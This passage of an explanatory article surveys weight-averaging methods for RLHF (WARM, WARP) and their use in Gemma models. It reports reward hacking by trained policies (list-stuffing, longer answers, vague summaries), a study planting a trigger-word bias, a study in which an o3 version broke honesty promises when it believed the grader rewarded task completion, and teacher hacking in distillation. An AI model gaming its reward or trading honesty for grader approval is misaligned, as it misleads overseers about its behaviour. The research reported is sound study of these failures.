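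Ensembles did not prevent reward hacking, even when their reward models came from different pre-training runs. In a test with a helpful assistant, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length and copied more from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. The reward models in the ensemble all rewarded these changes because they were trained on similar data and made the same errors on unfamiliar answers.

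*HARVE* (2026) finds both shared and separate weaknesses in eight open reward models. Each model had to score a good answer above one altered to exploit reward models, and average success rates ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. Every model had at least one weakness, and larger models were not reliably better. One attack, "hedge stripping", targets the preference for confident answers. Two of the models scored the good answer higher in only 21% and 40% of these cases, which is worse than guessing. An ensemble could combine models from several developers, but it would help little against an attack that works on most of them.

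### Later tests of WARM

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a bias that every training run would learn. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. A judge then ranked the answers by quality. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs cannot distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for the word.

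At the start, 19% of the policy's answers contained "AI". With WARM, the share rose to 100%, as it did with an ordinary reward model. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM, kept it to 59% and 67%. But they also improved the answers less by the judge's standard, with win rates over the starting policy of 64% and 70%, compared with more than 90% for WARM. One would expect this from the p² formula, because WARM kept what the runs had in common, which here included both the quality and the bias.

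The researchers built this correlation into the model on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The reward model was also not the only cause of the word's spread. In best-of-N tests, Hahm and colleagues found that the word spread even with outside reward models with no preference for it, because the answers containing it really were better.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) compares WARM with a method that averages weights inside a single reward model. The method copies some of the model's layers into eight "experts", trains these on preferences, and merges them back into ordinary layers. In policy training with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the better versions of this method generally earned a higher gold reward than WARM and ensembles of four models, though the gold reward still fell after its peak. The comparison is narrow because WARM averaged only three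 models and the gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies. On separate preference tests, none of the TinyLlama reward models with reported accuracy chose the preferred answer more than about 61% of the time.

### When there is no reward model to average

All these methods assume a reward model learned from preferences. Developers also train language models with automatic graders, which may only check whether a program passes its tests or an answer is correct. Such checks can also have loopholes, but a check written in ordinary code has no weights to average.

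Training against graders can also teach a model to seek the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave the models a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

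A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Making the reward more accurate, as WARM tries to do, would therefore not expose the difference.

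## WARP: averaging policies during reinforcement learning, and the Gemma models

WARM improves the score that a policy trains on but leaves the reinforcement learning itself unchanged. A few months after WARM, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) introduced a companion method, *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), which averages the policies.

WARP addresses a tradeoff in using a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model but limits its reward. In the team's runs on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, a policy trained with no penalty reached a KL of 200 after about 1,000 steps, largely by hacking the reward. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, the policy stayed close to the SFT model, but its reward stalled at about −0.62. With β at 0.01, it stalled at about −0.46.

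Ramé and colleagues therefore judge a policy by both its reward and KL, and look for the Pareto front between them. They treat KL as a measure of how much the policy has forgotten from its earlier training. They also found that policies with a higher KL gave less varied answers to the same prompt.

### A reference that follows the policy

WARP's first change is to the reference model in the KL penalty. Instead of the fixed SFT model, it uses a moving average of the policy's own weights, updated at every training step:

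θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ_policy, with μ = 0.01.

The average starts equal to the SFT model. The SFT weights still make up 37% of it after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. By then, the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes, and no longer how far it can move from the SFT model.

With this reference and β at 0.1, the policy reached higher rewards than any run with a fixed reference and a penalty, except at low KL, where the fixed-reference run with β at 0.01 did equally well. These runs all had the same budget of 9,000 steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. Ramé and colleagues say that a moving average of a policy often performs at least as well as the policy itself, which makes it a good model to stay close to.

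### Merging perpendicular updates

WARP trains M policies in this way from the same starting model, usually two, and merges them. The runs differ only in the order of their prompts. The merge works on task vectors, the differences between each trained policy's weights and the weights it started from. For two task vectors δ₁ and δ₂ with an angle Ω between them, spherical interpolation gives

θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂,

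where λ is 0.5 for an equal merge. The calculation is done separately for each of the model's 28 layers.

The formula matters because the task vectors turned out to be nearly perpendicular. Two task vectors of length 1 at a right angle illustrate the consequence in two dimensions.

| | Task vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Policy 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Linear average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
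| Spherical average | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Spherical average after stepping back to 0.3 | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.3 |

The linear average points in the same direction as the spherical one but loses 29% of the length, which pulls the merged model back towards its starting point. With five perpendicular vectors, it would lose 55%. In the experiments, linear merging accordingly lowered the KL and increased the reward less. Spherical merging gave a higher reward than either policy had alone, at a slightly higher KL, and merging up to five policies further improved the front between KL and reward.

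The team also tried scaling up the linear average. This closed part of the gap, but spherical merging stayed ahead at high rewards. A single scaling factor can't reproduce the spherical merge exactly, because the angle differs from layer to layer.

Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found smaller angles, typically between 40 and 80 degrees. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning drives runs further apart because each policy learns from its own answers, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same examples.

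The runs' updates are perpendicular, so they have no common direction in weight space. This fits poorly with the explanation behind WARM, that averaging keeps what the runs share and weakens what only one of them learned. Spherical merging also keeps 71% of each run's update, compared with 50% for a linear average, so it would probably reduce one run's mistakes less. None of the WARP experiments measures this.

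Outside WARP, plain averaging performs well compared with more elaborate merging formulas. *RegMean++* (2025) compares several ways of merging fine-tuned Gemma 2 models. On the 2-billion-parameter version, the plain average had the best overall score, 33.4, but its safety score of 37.6 was below the 40.9 of task arithmetic, which adds up scaled task vectors. On the 9-billion version, task arithmetic led with 53.9, and the plain average scored 53.6. The comparison doesn't settle whether plain averaging would perform as well in WARP, where the task vectors come from reinforcement learning on a single reward.

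### Stepping back and starting again

The merged policy has a high reward but also a high KL. WARP's third step moves it part of the way back towards the starting model:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_slerp.

At η = 1 this is the merged policy, and at η = 0 it is the starting model. Trying values in between requires no further training. As η falls from 1, the reward at first drops more slowly than the KL, so the intermediate models lie on a better reward-KL front than the successive policies from training.

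Ramé and colleagues give a partial proof. If a model's outputs change in proportion to its weights, a model with η at 0.3 has at most 30% of the merged policy's KL. Based on their plots, they assume that it also keeps at least 30% of the gain in reward. The proportionality is only approximate in a large network.

The model at η = 0.3 then becomes the starting point for another round, with new runs, a new merge and a new step back. In a test of the second round, starting from η = 0.5 worked better at high KL, while 0.3 worked better at KL below 65. The team compares η to a learning rate, where smaller steps give better results but take longer.

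Interpolating back toward the initial model helped much less after a single run. Averaging four checkpoints from that run before interpolating brought no improvement, so the merged policies evidently need to come from independent runs.

Most of these components already existed. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier methods that restart training from a moving average, use a moving average as the reference when training directly on preference pairs, or merge models to recover abilities lost in RLHF. WARP combines them in one procedure and repeats it.

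### Results on Gemma 7B

The team compared the policies with other models by having both answer the same held-out prompts. A policy scored 1.5 points for a "much better" answer, 1 for a "better" one, 0.5 for a "slightly better" one and 0 for a tie, with the corresponding negative scores when the other model won. The work the team cites for this method uses language models as judges. The step counts below are totals across all the runs used to produce each policy.

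| Policy | Reinforcement-learning steps | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release | not comparable | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving reference | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
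| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

If every preference were slight, a score of 0.18 would mean 36 more wins than losses in 100 comparisons. Mixtral is a much larger model, so this is a good result for Gemma 7B. But the gains stopped after the third round.

By the third round in the table, WARP had used about five times as many training steps as the single run. The team reports no single run of 46,000 steps, nor any other baseline with the same compute. Its own tests showed that longer runs gave better results, so some of the gain from 0.07 to 0.18 may come from more training. Merging clearly contributes something, since the merged policy gets a higher reward than either of the two policies it combines, but those two together took twice as much compute to train as one.

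The third-round policy beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on each of the standard benchmarks tested. It scored 66.8 against 55.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 31.0 against 25.6 on MATH (competition problems), and 45.4 against 39.0 on the programming test MBPP. On MMLU, which covers knowledge in many subjects, it led only by 57.6 to 56.4. These tests have correct answers, so a policy can't raise its score just by writing in a style that a reward model scores highly. However, Google trained the 1.1 release separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from averaging.

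### Reward hacking in WARP

Ramé and colleagues did not measure reward hacking directly. Unlike in the WARM experiments, they had no control reward, because they trained on the largest reward model available. They acknowledge that this model tracks human preferences well only at low KL and that a policy can hack it at higher KL.

Each round of WARP ends with a higher reward and a higher KL, so it moves into that less reliable region. The front between reward and KL improved in all five rounds, though by less each time, while the preference scores stopped improving after the third. This would be expected if the later rounds partly exploited the reward model's errors. But the evidence is weak, because the differences between rounds 3, 4 and 5 are small and the last two rounds had shorter runs.

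The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the policies' answers grew longer as KL rose, since reward models often give longer answers higher scores. Repeating WARP made this worse, as policies from the third round wrote longer answers than those from the first at the same KL. As with WARM, merging preserves a bias that all the runs share.

To reduce the length bias, the team subtracted 0.0005 points per unit of length from the reward in one run, which made the answers much shorter. Merging this policy with one trained without the penalty reduced the bias and also improved the front, probably because the two policies were more diverse. This resembles a rewarded soup, because the two policies were trained with different rewards. The fix also required someone to know about the bias and write a penalty for it.

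### Extra compute, debate and amplification

The WARP paper also contains Ramé's broadest claims about alignment. He and his co-authors describe the extra compute needed for several runs per round as "a feature rather than a bug". Developers scale up pre-training with more compute, but alignment has traditionally used little, partly because long training against a flawed reward does harm. They argue that if WARP prevents forgetting and memorisation, developers could use more compute for alignment to make models better and safer. The runs are independent until the merge, so different groups could train policies on private data and reward models and share only the weights.

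The results partly support this. More policies per merge helped, as did more rounds, until the preference scores levelled off at about 46,000 steps. But additional compute means more optimisation against the same reward model, and the growing length of the answers suggests that some of this optimisation exploits the reward model's biases. The claim about safety has little support so far, because none of the reported benchmarks tests safety.

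Ramé and colleagues also call merging "an effective alternative to debate", with agents communicating through weights instead of text. In AI safety, debate is a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The idea is that people can assess arguments about questions they couldn't answer alone. WARP's policies exchange nothing until training is over. Merging them resembles debate in pooling what several models have learned, but it involves no opposing sides, no judge and no arguments that a person could check, so it lacks the human oversight for which debate was proposed.

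WARP is somewhat more like iterated amplification, a scheme proposed by Christiano and colleagues. In that scheme, a person works on a hard task with help from several copies of an AI system, and the next system learns from the result. Repeating this is meant to provide a training signal for tasks that people can't judge unaided. WARP also combines several models and uses the result to start the next round. But it keeps the same reward model throughout, so repeating the process improves the policy without improving the training signal.

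The WARP paper cautions that if repeated self-improvement of this kind is the way forward, developers would need to repeat their safety assessments too, to catch risks early. It also says that WARP leaves other problems of RLHF unsolved and should be only one part of a broader framework for responsible AI.

### Averaging in the Gemma models

Google DeepMind used "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and BOND to train its released Gemma 3 models with reinforcement learning, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). BOND, which Ramé also co-developed, trains a policy to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N sampling would pick. Ramé is one of the report's 16 co-first authors and also co-authored *Gemma 2* (2024).

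Gemma 3 was trained with rewards from weight-averaged reward models based on human feedback, and with other rewards from running code and checking answers to math problems. WARM can't improve these automatic checks, but WARP can be used with them because it averages policies and works with any reward.

Gemma 3 scored much higher than its predecessor. For the 27-billion-parameter versions, the MATH score rose from 55.6 to 89.0, and the rating from blind comparisons by human users rose from 1220 to 1338. It is unknown how much averaging contributed, because Google DeepMind also changed the distillation, the rewards and the architecture. The report's ablations, experiments that vary one component at a time, cover matters such as attention layers and image resolution but not averaging. The report also does not explain how the "improved versions" differ from the published methods. The use of averaging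 in Gemma 3 shows that Ramé's colleagues found it practical at this scale, but it is not an independent test of the method.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which lists Ramé as a core contributor, names no averaging method for either reward models or policies. It describes the post-training only as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. Averaging may well still have been used, but the report doesn't confirm it.

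### Teacher hacking

Besides reinforcement learning, Gemma 3's post-training relied on distillation from a large teacher model. Like a reward model's scores, a teacher's answers only approximate what developers would ideally want. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025), Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, including Ramé, asked whether a student can exploit a teacher's errors as a policy exploits those of a reward model.

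To find out, they needed to know the truth that the teacher was approximating, so they used one language model, the oracle, as that truth. They trained a teacher to imitate the oracle, and then a student to imitate the teacher. Teacher hacking occurs when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. The oracle has the same role as the control reward in WARM.

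Tiapkin and colleagues found that hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed dataset. The student's error normally falls roughly as a power of the number of training steps, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. A departure from that line signalled hacking.

Generating new data during training largely prevented the problem, and the researchers identify data diversity as the key factor. With a fixed dataset, a student sees the same examples repeatedly and can fit the teacher's peculiarities on them. One of the distillation methods cited in the Gemma 3 report already uses fresh data, by training the student on its own answers.
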